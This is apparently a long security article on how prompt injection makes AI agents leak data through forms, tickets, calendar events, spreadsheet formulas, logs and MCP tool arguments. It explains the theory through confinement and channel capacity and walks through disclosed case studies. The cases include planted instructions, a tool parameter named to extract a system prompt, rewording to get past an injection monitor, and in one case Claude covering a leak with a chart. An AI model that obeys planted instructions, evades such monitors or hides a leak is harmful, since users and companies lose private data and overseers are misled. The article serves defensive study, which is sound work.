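The best-known version of this argument is the "lethal trifecta", which Willison described in June 2025. He wrote that an agent is dangerous if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He was addressing people whose assistant might be tricked by an outsider. In a direct injection like Ho's, the user is the outsider, the user's message is the untrusted content, and the system prompt is the private data.

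Willison uses "external communication" broadly. He called the possible routes "almost limitless" and included loading an image and offering the user a link to click. A developer who takes the term to mean only actions like sending an email or calling a website could conclude that an assistant confined to the company's own systems can't communicate externally.

A month later, Willison (2025) applied it to a database in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, which discusses a scenario from the security company General Analysis. A developer asks a coding assistant to list recent support tickets. The assistant has full access to the company's database through a connector made by Supabase, a database provider. An attacker has filed one of the tickets and planted instructions in it. The assistant follows them and copies a private table into a new message on that ticket, and the attacker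 reads the message there.

The assistant wrote only to the company's own database, but a customer could read the record. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* also describes the private data being written back into a text field that the attacker could see. Willison counted the database write as the communication part of the trifecta and noted that making the connector read-only removes it. He still considered the risk enormous in read-only mode. An assistant with other tools may have other ways to send data out.

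The four conditions split what Willison calls external communication into a write path and a read path because developers can block either one. They can stop the assistant from adding messages to tickets, or let it add only internal notes that customers never see. Willison reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all the attacks he had collected, usually by blocking the way data got out. The planted instructions could still reach the model, but it could no longer send out what it found.

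Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and widens its third part to "change state or communicate externally". Under this rule, an agent may have at most two of the three properties in one session unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it. Changing state includes every write to a record, even one no outsider can read, because Meta also wants to prevent damage such as unwanted actions on a user's behalf. This is broader than necessary as a test for leaks, but it means developers don't have to know who can read each record.

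Meta accepts human approval as supervision, but approval would not have protected Ho's target, because the person approving was the attacker. Approval helps when an outsider's instructions make the assistant write something and an honest user reviews it, provided the user can recognise the secret and nobody else has seen it yet.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists were working on a version of this problem fifty years before language models had tools. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, called the service, on private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. The customer can see from wrong results that the service has done its job badly, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

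Lampson listed ways the service could leak the data. It could write the data to a permanent file in its owner's directory for the owner to collect later, create a temporary file and give the owner access, or send a message to another of the owner's programs. It could also encode the data in the bill, which the owner has to receive. Lampson grouped these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. One covert channel is the load the service puts on the computer, which another program can observe.

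In an application like Ho's target, the model corresponds to Lampson's service, the company that wrote the system prompt to the customer, and the attacker to the service's owner. A form field or a support ticket corresponds to storage. The fixed chat reply resembles the bill because it must be sent, but its form is restricted. Lampson estimated that suitable restrictions could reduce what a bill leaks to "a few bits or tens of bits", and warned that eliminating the leak would take much more.

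Unlike Lampson's service, which its owner may have written to steal data, a model has no such owner, and an attacker can control it for only a request or two. But developers can't predict which requests the model will follow, so it makes sense to plan as if it might follow the worst one.

Lampson's simplest rule for confining a program, total isolation, forbids it to call any other program. Lampson considered this impractical, and it would leave an assistant without tools. A looser rule allows calls to programs that are trusted or are themselves confined. For the lamp shop's assistant, the rule would cover the ticket system and anything the ticket system passes text to, such as an email notification or the contractor's dashboard.

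Lampson's rule for legitimate and covert channels was masking, which means that the customer, not the service, determines everything that goes into the channel. The lamp shop could do this for the order number by having its own software copy it from the order page the customer has open. It could not do this for the problem description if it wants the model to write one. Where complete enforcement is impractical, Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of the covert channels and accepting some leakage. The shop can make the same compromise with a form field by limiting the values the model can put in it.

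Lampson also doubted that there was a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Developers may therefore secure the chat, which is the obvious output, but overlook the form because it looks like part of the user interface.

### The confused deputy

Lampson's analysis covers how data gets out of a program designed to leak it, but not why a program without that purpose would help an attacker. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives an example from Tymshare, a company that sold computing time.

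Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. That directory also contained the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

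Hardy traced the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority. The user gave it permission to write the user's files, and Tymshare gave it permission to write in the directory. The compiler had no way to specify which permission it was using for which file. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify a file and grant access to it. The user would have to supply a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing records could not direct the compiler to them.

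An assistant also uses one party's permissions while working for another. The developer lets it read the system prompt, and the user asks it to fill in a form. David C argues that an ordinary confused deputy can be fixed but a language model is "inherently confusable", so developers should limit what it can do when someone confuses it. He repeats a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Applied to Ho's target, the rule would keep anything the user may not read, including a confidential system prompt, out of the model's context while it handles an ordinary user's request.

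Hardy's remedy would not have been enough to prevent this leak. His compiler wrote ordinary debugging text to the wrong file, but Ho's assistant put the prompt in the email address field, which it was supposed to fill in. A capability for that field would have allowed the write. A system that limits where a model may write must also limit what it can write there or who can read it.

### Noninterference

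Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined exactly what it means for no information to get through. They modelled a system as a machine that accepts commands from users and shows each user some output. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

To state this formally, let *w* be any sequence of commands from all users, and let *w′* be the same sequence after deleting every command from group G. Group G does not interfere with user *u* if

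output to *u* after *w* = output to *u* after *w′*

for every possible *w*. In one of their examples, the commands are those that create, change or delete a certain file. If these commands do not interfere with a user, and the file did not exist at the start, the system will always tell that user that it doesn't exist, whatever anyone else has done with it.

For an assistant, the developer setting the secret can count as the command. Noninterference then requires that changing the secret changes nothing the attacker can observe in all the outputs taken together. In principle, a tester could check this by sending the same requests to two copies of the application that differ only in the secret and comparing everything the attacker would see. Because models choose their words partly at random, the tester would have to run each copy many times and compare how often each combination of outputs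 occurs.

Ho's target would have passed this test if the tester had looked only at the chat, because the stock message asking the user to check the details would be the same whatever the system prompt contained. The application fails on the first attempt when the tester also checks the email field.

Testing each output separately is also not enough. Suppose one field contains a random digit, and another contains the sum of that digit and a secret digit, with any tens dropped. Each field on its own looks random and reveals nothing, but anyone who sees both can recover the secret digit by subtraction. A cruder version works against real monitoring tools. Lan and colleagues had an agent split sensitive text across several web requests, which reduced the leakage measured in any single request by 73 percent and got past simple filters.

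Full noninterference is too strict for most of a system prompt. Developers write the prompt to change what the assistant does, so a prompt that works necessarily affects what users see. This is why, as OWASP observes, attackers can learn many of the rules by using the application. Noninterference makes more sense for data that should not affect the attacker's session, such as a password or another customer's address.

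Costa and colleagues calculate that even there, enforcing it would essentially mean barring an agent from any tool that may write where an outsider can look, once the agent has used a tool that may read secret data. Their system, FIDES, enforces a weaker property that blocks direct copying, but an observer who can see the order of the agent's tool calls may still learn a little from its decisions. *Belief in Information Flow* describes another compromise, permitting a limited flow, such as at most *k* bits each time a program runs.

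Counting bits requires connecting Goguen and Meseguer's yes-or-no definition to information theory, Claude Shannon's mathematics of communication. Millen (1987) made this connection in *Covert Channel Capacity* by treating the whole computer as a channel from one user to another. Millen proved that noninterference implies zero information flow, as long as the first user's inputs are independent of everyone else's.

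A system can violate noninterference without leaking information. In Millen's example, three users can flip a switch, and the second looks at its position. If she knows what the third user did, she can learn one bit from each look: whether the first user flipped the switch an odd or even number of times. If the third user's flips are random and unknown to her, she learns nothing about the first user from the position. The system violates noninterference in both cases, because the definition is based on the worst case for what an observer knows. That worst case is a suitable assumption for an attacker who can choose the requests and repeat them.

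### How much fits through a field

Suppose a field accepts *k* different values. One write can then distinguish between at most *k* possibilities, two writes between *k* × *k*, and *n* writes between *kⁿ*. To pick out one secret from *N* candidates, an attacker needs *kⁿ* to be at least *N*. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

*n* ≥ log₂ *N* / log₂ *k*.

The numerator is the size of the secret in bits, and the denominator, log₂ *k*, is the most that one write can carry.

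A 4,000-character system prompt is 32,000 bits at 8 bits per character. The table compares it with a 128-bit key, a random string of 128 zeros and ones used to protect encrypted data.

| Field | Allowed values | Most bits per write | Writes for the prompt | Writes for the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 characters of free text | 2⁸⁰⁰ | 800 | 40 | 1 |
| Four-digit number | 10,000 | 13.29 | 2,409 | 10 |
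| One of eight categories | 8 | 3 | 10,667 | 43 |
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 32,000 | 128 |

The key takes ten four-digit writes to leak because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. Nine writes can distinguish only 10³⁶ possibilities, but ten can distinguish 10⁴⁰.

Checking the format of a text field reduces its capacity much less than replacing the field with a number. Suppose Ho's form had accepted only valid email addresses and allowed 60 lower-case letters and digits before the "@". Those 60 characters could carry about 310 bits, so an attacker could extract the prompt in 104 writes. The check would have rejected Ho's Base64 string, but an attacker who adapted the encoding would need fewer than three times as many requests.

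The formula also applies to the locked chat. If an assistant has 20 stock replies, and a request can make the choice between them depend on something in the context, each reply can carry up to log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. So locking the chat turns a very wide channel into a narrow one. A design in which the model only selects actions and never fills in a parameter also leaves a narrow channel if the attacker can see which action the model selected.

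Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, showed that an agent's choices alone can reveal what its user asked about. In their attack, an agent researching a user's question comes across a link to the attacker's website, which offers references on several distinct topics. The agent requests the page it needs, and the attacker learns from the request what the agent is looking for. The next page offers narrower topics, and so on. No outgoing request contains any of the user's words. On 500 questions from the StackExchange websites, the attack recovered the concepts in the question with an average F1 score of 0.89, where 1 means it found all of them and added no wrong ones. It needed an average of 6.5 choices per question.

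Unlike a user's topic, a password doesn't naturally influence which page an agent opens. To extract a password through the agent's choices, an attacker would also have to get the model to follow an instruction to base those choices on the password. Liang and colleagues did not test this.

In tests, real channels carried less than their theoretical capacity. With four candidate topics, the agent's choice of page and the timing of its requests could each carry 2 bits in theory. When the agent responded at all, the attacker identified the right topic 93.8 percent of the time from the choice of page, but only 58.6 percent of the time from the timing. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over the other three topics, those rates correspond to about 1.6 bits and 0.4 bits.

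The figures in the table also assume ideal conditions, in which the attacker gets the maximum out of every write and the model never makes a mistake. Compression would reduce the number of writes needed for a prompt, because ordinary language is repetitive, but a random key cannot be compressed. At 2 bits a character instead of 8, the prompt would take 603 four-digit writes instead of 2,409. A model may not compress text that way reliably, but an attacker who wants only the gist can ask for a short summary.

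Errors increase the number of writes a leak needs. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, a channel based on whether the agent made a request got 6.2 percent of its bits wrong. If a yes/no field had the same error rate, and each error were independent, all 128 bits of a key would come out right only about once in 3,600 attempts. Writing each bit five times and taking the majority would raise the chance to about three in four, but would take 640 writes. Repetition helps less if the model misreads the same part of the key every time. In general, though, noise slows a leak without stopping it. Lampson pointed out in 1973 that, with the right encoding, a covert channel can carry information however small the effect, provided it isn't zero.

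Strict types can therefore make copying a long prompt impractical. At one request a minute, an attacker could extract 4,000 characters through Ho's free-text field in 40 minutes. Extracting the same text would take 40 hours through a four-digit number field and more than three weeks through a yes/no field. A script could send requests much faster, so the protection also depends on the application limiting the number of requests or on someone noticing thousands of strange ones.

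A short secret can leak quickly even through a channel whose long-run capacity is zero. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, warned against judging a channel only by that capacity. They described a channel in which the first bit takes one unit of time to send, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. Its capacity is zero because the average rate keeps falling towards zero, but it delivers a four-bit message without error in 15 units. They proposed a "small message criterion" that also accounts for how long the sensitive message is and how accurately it arrives.

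By that standard, typing alone is poor protection for a four-digit field if the context contains a key, because the key could leak in ten writes. The $5,000 transaction limit in OWASP's bank example would fit in one write. A yes/no field can reveal in a single write whether a particular customer is behind on a loan, and the value would pass any type check.

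## Which form fields and shared records have leaked data in real products?

Ho typed the request and read the result on the same screen. An attacker who uses indirect injection usually can't see the victim's screen, so the model has to put the data somewhere the attacker can read it. Between February 2025 and January 2026, researchers demonstrated such leaks with a browser agent, a database connector and a calendar assistant. The leaked data was contact details, access tokens and meeting summaries, not system prompts. The researchers staged all three attacks themselves, so none is a known theft.

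### A form that sent text before anyone submitted it

The browser agent was ChatGPT Operator, whose system prompt told it to ask the user before the final step of any task with outside effects. Rehberger wanted to make it leak data from a website where its user was logged in. In testing, Rehberger noticed that Operator followed links readily, and that it often asked for confirmation before submitting a form but hardly ever before typing in one.

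Rehberger therefore built a web page with a text box that sent its contents to the page's server immediately, without a button press. He put the instructions for Operator in an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An issue is a bug report or request, and on most projects strangers can create one. His issue presented the page as a tool for Operator to use.

Acting as the victim, Rehberger pasted the issue's URL into Operator or asked it to investigate the issue. Operator opened the issue and followed the link to the page. In some runs it typed a test message there, which the server received immediately. It then returned to the issue for the rest of its instructions, opened the user's account settings on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and copied the private email address. The attacker received the email address as soon as Operator pasted it into the page's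 text box. The same method obtained an address and phone number from a Booking.com account.

The user could have watched all of this, and on some sites Operator displayed a message asking them to. It also asked questions in the chat before certain actions. When it moved between websites, it sometimes paused for 20 seconds or more and then showed a separate warning. Most of these warnings were only general notices that websites might contain conflicting instructions, and didn't identify the suspicious text. Operator never asked for confirmation before submitting a form, because the page had sent the text without a submission.

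OpenAI's monitor for prompt injections caught some of Rehberger's attempts. Rehberger refined the wording, waited a few days and tried again, which often worked at first. Tests that required Operator to press an "Update" button generally failed. In one early run, Operator changed the user's GitHub status without asking, but Rehberger could not reproduce that. The post shows that the gap existed but gives no success rate, so it is unclear how often an attacker could have used it.

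Rehberger reported the attack to OpenAI about three weeks before publishing it. The demonstrations worked quite reliably for roughly the first two weeks and then stopped, and OpenAI did not explain what it had changed. It may have started checking what Operator typed, or it may have blocked only this scenario. If it blocked only this scenario, the problem would extend to ordinary websites because, as Rehberger points out, some modern applications save changes automatically. In those applications, an agent that asks for confirmation only before pressing "Save" would save the data without asking.

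In January 2026, Willison described an attack on the AI assistant in the email program Superhuman. The user asked for a summary of recent mail, which included an email containing planted instructions. The assistant then submitted text from dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to the attacker's Google Form.

Superhuman's rules allowed it to load images from docs.google.com. Google Forms uses the same site and accepts answers written into a web address, so the program filled in the form when it requested an "image" from such an address. The attacker could then read the emails in the form's responses. Superhuman treated the report as high priority and issued a fix.

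### Access tokens in a support ticket

In the Supabase scenario, which General Analysis published in mid-2025, the company's own support system delivered the data, so the attacker didn't need a website or a form. The coding assistant was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It reached the database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data.

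When the developer asked for recent tickets, the planted instructions made Cursor copy a table called "integration_tokens" into the attacker's ticket. Tokens like these usually let one service log in to another, so an attacker with them may get into the connected services.

Supabase's databases offer row-level security, which controls which rows each database role can read or change. A company can use it, for example, to let customers see only their own tickets. But Cursor was using the "service_role" role, which is exempt from these rules, according to the General Analysis passage that Willison quotes. The database therefore returned the tokens.

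Row-level security could not help afterwards either, because a row's protection does not carry over when its contents are copied elsewhere. Once the tokens were in a message on the attacker's own ticket, a rule that lets customers read their own tickets would have let the attacker read the tokens.

Supabase notes that most MCP clients, including Cursor, ask the user to approve each tool call. If Cursor was set to ask, the developer might have noticed that the assistant was querying a table of tokens when asked for a list of tickets, and could have stopped the attack. But Supabase warns that users tire of approving requests and that part of a request may be off the screen.

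A Supabase engineer responded on Hacker News in July 2025. A few weeks earlier, Supabase had begun wrapping query results in text that discouraged the model from following instructions found in the data. It had also changed its documentation to encourage read-only access and written automated tests to check that weaker models resisted the attack. According to the engineer, the published attacks then stopped working, even against less capable models like Anthropic's Haiku 3.5. The engineer called these measures mitigations rather than a solution, and complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process or answered its messages.

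In its official reply in September, Supabase was more critical of its own defences. It acknowledged that the warnings around query results, and its experiments with models that detect dangerous content, had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. Its main advice was never to connect an AI agent directly to production data, the live data of a running application. Supabase conceded that many of its users build applications alone with AI tools, have no security team and develop directly on the production database.

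Supabase also replied that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP, and that MCP does not "bypass" row-level security, which it said remains fully enforced. But it accepted that the connector had operated with higher privileges in this case. Pomerium, which sells access controls for MCP, agrees with General Analysis in its post *When AI Has Root* and describes the role as bypassing the rules. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because the rules were in force but didn't apply to the role that Cursor was using.

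Supabase planned several changes, including access tokens with narrower permissions and a connector that would use a project's existing access rules. The connector would address the cause more directly than warnings to the model, provided the assistant's role is not exempt from those rules. Supabase now hosts its own MCP server and recommends using read-only mode by default, but developers have to turn it on through a setting in the server's URL.

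### Private meetings in a new calendar event

A database administrator's access is unusual, but a calendar assistant needs to see its user's appointments. *Weaponizing Calendar Invites*, a report from the security company Miggo, describes how an outsider used an invitation to exploit that access in Google's Gemini. Gemini reads the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of events so that it can answer questions about the user's schedule.

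A Miggo researcher created a calendar event with instructions in its description and invited the target. The instructions had no effect until the target asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether Saturday was free. To answer, Gemini loaded the relevant events, including the planted one. It then summarised the target's meetings on a particular day, including private ones, and wrote the summary into the description of a new event. In the chat, it replied only that the slot was free.

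The target had to ask Gemini something for the attack to work, so Miggo's claim that it worked "without any direct user interaction" is slightly too strong. But people use a calendar assistant to ask about their calendar, so an attacker would only have to wait. The target could have found the summary by opening the new event in their own calendar, but few people would check after hearing that they had nothing scheduled.

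The attacker could read the summary only if the calendar's settings allowed it. Miggo writes that the event was visible to the attacker in "many enterprise calendar configurations", but does not name the settings or estimate how many companies use them. TechRepublic's *Google Gemini Flaw Let Attackers Access Private Calendar Data* (2026) refers instead to "some" workplace set-ups. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that the attacker could access the event, without mentioning this condition.

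A stranger who can send invitations can't normally open the recipient's calendar, so the likeliest attacker is a colleague in a company whose staff can see the details of one another's events, or someone who has taken over a colleague's account. The colleague could already see the details of ordinary meetings, but not those of events marked private. The attack would copy the private details into an event that isn't marked private, where the colleague could read them.

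Google already used a separate language model to detect malicious prompts, but it did not stop the attack. Miggo says this was because the instructions resembled a plausible user request and so contained no obviously dangerous wording. Google confirmed the findings and mitigated the flaw, but Miggo does not describe the fix. Miggo published its report in January 2026, but its example uses Saturday 19 July, which matches the 2025 calendar, so the researchers may have tested a version of Gemini that was about six months old by then.

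### What the attacker needed to read the data

In each of these attacks, the model wrote the data to a different kind of place, and that place determined who could have carried out the attack.

| Product | Where the data went | What the attacker needed to read it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Operator | A text box on the attacker's web page | A web server |
| Supabase with Cursor | A message on the attacker's support ticket | A customer account that can open tickets |
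| Gemini in Google Calendar | A new event in the victim's calendar | Permission to see the event's details |

Anyone with a web server could have received data from Operator, even with no connection to the victim. Reading the support ticket required an account, which companies want customers to have. The calendar attack exposed data to the fewest people, since reading it required access that a company normally gives only to its own staff.

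A defence that stops one of these leaks may do nothing about the others. If Operator had refused to visit unfamiliar websites, Rehberger's page would have received no data. That restriction would not have stopped the leaks of the tokens or the meetings, because the model wrote both into the service it was already working with. Marking every event that Gemini creates as private would probably have kept colleagues from reading the summary, but a support ticket can't be hidden from the customer who opened it.

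The victim also has more time to stop the leak in the ticket and calendar attacks than in Rehberger's, where his server received the email address the moment Operator pasted it. An employee who notices the ticket message or calendar event before the attacker reads it can delete it. The company in the Supabase scenario could also cancel the stolen tokens and issue new ones, but meeting details can't be made secret again once an attacker has read them.

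### Other tickets and comment threads

Support tickets are a convenient target because outsiders write them and employees with more access read them. *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) demonstrated an attack like the one on Supabase against Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk product. An outsider submitted a ticket, and a support engineer processed it with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through Atlassian's MCP server. The model fetched internal data that the outsider was not allowed to see and wrote it into the ticket.

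The outsider never had access to the MCP server; the model used it with the engineer's permissions. Waizel and colleagues at the security company Cato Networks found many public service portals with a simple Google search, though they did not test whether those companies used AI on their tickets. They consider the problem a general pattern rather than one vendor's fault. Atlassian has warned customers in a published note that AI models used through MCP are highly susceptible to unexpected instructions.

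Restricting the assistant that reads tickets to that one job can fail as a precaution. Aaron Costello, then at the security company AppOmni, showed how in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage incidents and internal requests. He set up two ready-made agents from ServiceNow's Now Assist product for an administrator. One reads and categorises incident tickets, and the other can read, create and update records.

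Costello then created an account that could file tickets but not read anyone else's. He used it to file a ticket whose description asked the agent to copy text from a restricted ticket into the new one, and to find another agent if it couldn't. When the administrator set the agents to work on the ticket, they copied the restricted text into it, and the low-privileged account could read it there. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

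AppOmni traces this to several default settings. Agents published to the same channel join the same team, and each is "discoverable", meaning the software can call on it when another agent cannot finish a task. By default, the agents also work with the privileges of the person who started the conversation, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. In other tests, Costello got agents to email record contents to an outsider and to give a malicious user the administrator role.

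*ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (The Hacker News, November 2025) reported that ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks. AppOmni, which sells a tool for monitoring such agents, also recommends using ServiceNow's own settings to put agents that read outsiders' text in a different team from agents that change records, and to require a person to approve each change.

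More valuable data has leaked through comment threads on GitHub. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed an attack he had developed with two Johns Hopkins University researchers against three AI agents that run automatically in software projects. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review read the attack's instructions in the title of a proposed code change. It then ran commands, extracted credentials and reported them as a security finding or in a log entry. Google's Gemini CLI Action took its instructions from an issue and its comments, and disclosed a complete API key, a kind of password for software.

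To attack GitHub's Copilot Agent, the researchers hid the instructions in an HTML comment. This attack required the victim to assign the issue to Copilot, while the other two agents started automatically. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* explains that the attacker needed no outside server, because GitHub both delivered the instructions and returned the credentials.

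All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic classified the problem as critical, paid a $100 reward and blocked one command. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the system prompt. GitHub paid $500 and called the problem a known architectural limitation. Guan objects that the Gemini and Claude agents kept more tools than they needed, although he did not attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's fix. His objection is strongest against Google's fix, which only added text to the context.

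### Spreadsheet cells that make web requests

A model can also leak data by writing to a spreadsheet that the attacker never sees. Some spreadsheet formulas, such as IMAGE, fetch content from a web address. If a model writes an IMAGE formula with confidential figures in an address on the attacker's server, the spreadsheet program sends the figures to that server when it tries to load the picture.

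PromptArmor's *CellShock* demonstrated a leak through a spreadsheet formula in November 2025, using a beta version of Claude for Excel, Anthropic's spreadsheet assistant. The user had a confidential financial model in one sheet and copied industry statistics from an outside source into another. The statistics contained instructions hidden as blue text on a blue background. When the user asked for a visualisation comparing the two, Claude inserted an IMAGE formula whose web address contained a summary of the financial model. Loading the image sent revenue projections and profit margins to the attacker's server, which returned a white image one pixel wide.

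Claude asked for permission, but the request was labelled "Add visualization" and stated only that Claude wanted to set a range of cells, so the user could not see the formula or the address. Excel has its own warnings about external connections, but not in every situation. They do not appear, for example, in a workbook that the user created on the same computer, as in this test.

In some runs, Claude checked the cell before the picture had loaded, concluded that something had gone wrong and inserted an ordinary chart over it. The request had already sent the data to the attacker, and the chart hid the evidence from the user.

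After PromptArmor reported the problem, Anthropic added a warning that displays any formula capable of making a web request. PromptArmor found that the warning did not always appear and did not show certain invisible characters, which could still carry data in the address. Anthropic had also introduced a new default model, Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted the instructions much better, though PromptArmor gives no figures. The older Sonnet 4.5 remained available and still followed them.

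Sheets AI, a spreadsheet product from the finance-software company Ramp, had the same weakness. PromptArmor's *Ramp’s Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* reports that the assistant inserted the formula without asking the user. PromptArmor reported the problem on 19 February 2026. Ramp acknowledged the report on 14 March, blaming the delay on a change in its disclosure programme, and said on 16 March that it had resolved the issue.

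Requiring approval for cell edits can also fail to stop a leak, because data can leave without one. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* described an attack that began with the same kind of hidden text in an imported sheet. OpenAI's assistant ran the attacker's script instead of writing a formula, using the permissions the user had granted the extension. The script sent out the open workbook, found a link in it to another workbook, and continued until it had taken 12.

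The script ran even though the user had turned off automatic edits, and pressing the "stop" button did not interrupt it. PromptArmor reported the attack to OpenAI on 8 May and followed up twice, but had received only an automated reply when it published its findings on 27 May.

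## How do logs, tool arguments and files carry data out?

An attacker who runs one of an assistant's tools can plant text in the tool's description instead of in a ticket or a spreadsheet. The model reads the description before it starts work, and the attacker receives whatever the model writes in the tool's arguments. Outside tools are now easy to add through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that connected Cursor to the database in the Supabase attack.

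Anthropic launched MCP in November 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Critical MCP and A2A Flaws* (2025). The program the user works in, such as Cursor or the Claude desktop app, connects to one or more MCP servers, which offer tools for services like email, calendars and banking. Each server sends the program the name, description and parameters of each of its tools. When the model calls a tool, the program passes the arguments to that tool's server.

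Embrace The Red's *MCP*, a post on Rehberger's security blog, points out that tool titles, descriptions and parameter names become part of the prompt, so merely enabling a server lets its operator write text that the model reads. Researchers call planting instructions in a tool's description "tool poisoning". One server can't read another's data, but the model sees the results from all of them and could copy a bank balance into an argument for a weather tool.

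### Tools disguised as loggers

Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) gives an early example, a tool whose description made the model hand over the conversation once the user wrote "thank you". An attack that waits for a phrase stays hidden longer than one that steals data on every call, and the attacker can choose a phrase that people tend to use in valuable conversations.

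In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models send data to a tool presented as a logger. The attacker's server offers the logging tool, and a tool description on the same server contains instructions to use it. The instructions specify when to log and which tool to use, give a formal reason such as compliance, and state that the step is mandatory. The user asks for something unrelated, such as a list of recent changes to a project on GitHub, and the agent gets the list from GitHub's server. Before replying, the agent sends the logging tool the user's request, the name of the server that handled it, that server's response and the answer it is about to give. It then gives the user the answer as usual.

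The researchers tried this on 555 requests, using four models and five servers for software projects, maps, payments, web browsing and market data. They counted an attack as successful only if the logging call came directly after the last legitimate call. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and server, 63 to 100 percent of attacks succeeded, and 77 to 96 percent of the logged fields were accurate. The other two combinations scored zero because GPT-5 produced invalid tool calls on those servers and couldn't complete any task, even without an attack.

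The results for GitHub show how much the wording mattered:

| Model | Success with a plain instruction | Success with the four-part instruction | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under the four-part attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 62.6% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 71.9% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 100% | 72.1% | 50.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.0% | 84.9% | 63.5% | 62.5% |

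Careful wording helped a lot against GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, but the others mostly complied with a plain request to log. In a separate test on GPT-4o, the best description that only named the logging tool worked 12 percent of the time, while the best four-part version worked 67 percent of the time. Saying when to log made the largest difference. Some of that gain may come from the scoring, which didn't count logging calls made earlier in the task.

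GPT-5 also completed far fewer GitHub and map tasks under attack, which a user might notice. In the other 16 working combinations, task completion changed by less than seven percentage points.

Hu and colleagues reproduced the attack in two real products, testing one configuration of each: Cursor with GPT-5.1 and the Claude desktop app with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The attack works only if someone has enabled the attacker's server and the program allows the logging call without a separate approval. They didn't estimate how often both conditions are met.

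Malicious tool descriptions are hard to screen out because harmless ones also contain instructions on when and how to use a tool. One detector flagged 91 percent of the malicious descriptions, but also 86 percent of the harmless ones. GPT-4o, used as an auditor, flagged only 11 percent of the malicious ones.

A logging tool can also collect data from services unrelated to its own server. In *Lateral Data Exfiltration in MCP*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, one compromised server provided a covert logging tool to agents that were also connected to other servers. The agents called the tool on their own in 90.7 percent of 360 interactions, and it captured all the banking operations that ran through another server. The percentage is probably an average over groups of different sizes, because no whole number of interactions out of 360 rounds to 90.7 percent.

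The study derives a "weakest-link property" from this: the data an agent can reach is only as confidential as its least secure server allows. Someone who connects a well-protected bank and a hobbyist's weather service to the same agent is trusting the hobbyist with the bank data. *Trivial Trojans* had already demonstrated theft across servers in July 2025. The property depends on the program putting every server's results in one context and letting the model call tools freely. If the program asked for permission before sending bank data to a weather tool, the bank data would depend less on the weather service's security. As in *Log-To-Leak*, the experiments were controlled and started with the malicious server already connected, so the 90.7 percent rate does not measure an ordinary user's chance of losing data.

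### Tool parameters that ask for the system prompt

In the spring of 2025, two security companies tried to obtain a system prompt through a tool's arguments. The system prompt was not one of the four fields in *Log-To-Leak*.

In April, Tenable's *MCP Prompt Injection* described a tool built for a harmless purpose, logging every tool call an agent made. Its description included instructions for the model to run it before any other tool and enter the name of the next tool and the user's request. Some models did this reliably, some only occasionally, and others only after the researcher asked about it.

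The researcher then made a version that asked for the system prompt, supposedly to analyse it, and returned a score to make the analysis look real. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental wrote what looked like part of their instructions for running tools. GPT-4o wrote something different each time, which suggests it was making the text up. The researcher was not certain whether any of the text was genuine.

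*Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters* (Pearcy, 2025), a post for the security company HiddenLayer, describes a test with a tool that added two numbers. Pearcy gave the tool an extra parameter, named after the system prompt, which it never used. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 called the tool in the Claude desktop app to do a sum, it filled in the two numbers and put what appeared to be its entire system prompt in the extra parameter. The tool's description contained no instruction to do this, but models work out what to put in a parameter partly from its name, and here the name was enough. With other parameter names, Pearcy got the conversation so far, a list of the tools on other servers, and the inputs and outputs of earlier tool calls.

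Pearcy compared the extracted prompt with older Claude prompts that were already online. It was very similar, but had some unpublished differences, such as those about the model's knowledge cut-off and the 2024 US presidential election, as one would expect in a newer version. The simpler explanation is that the model copied the prompt from its own context, although it might have learnt the older prompts from the web during training. Nobody outside Anthropic could confirm the new passages without the developer's original. Pearcy says the app didn't always give the same response, but reports no success rate.

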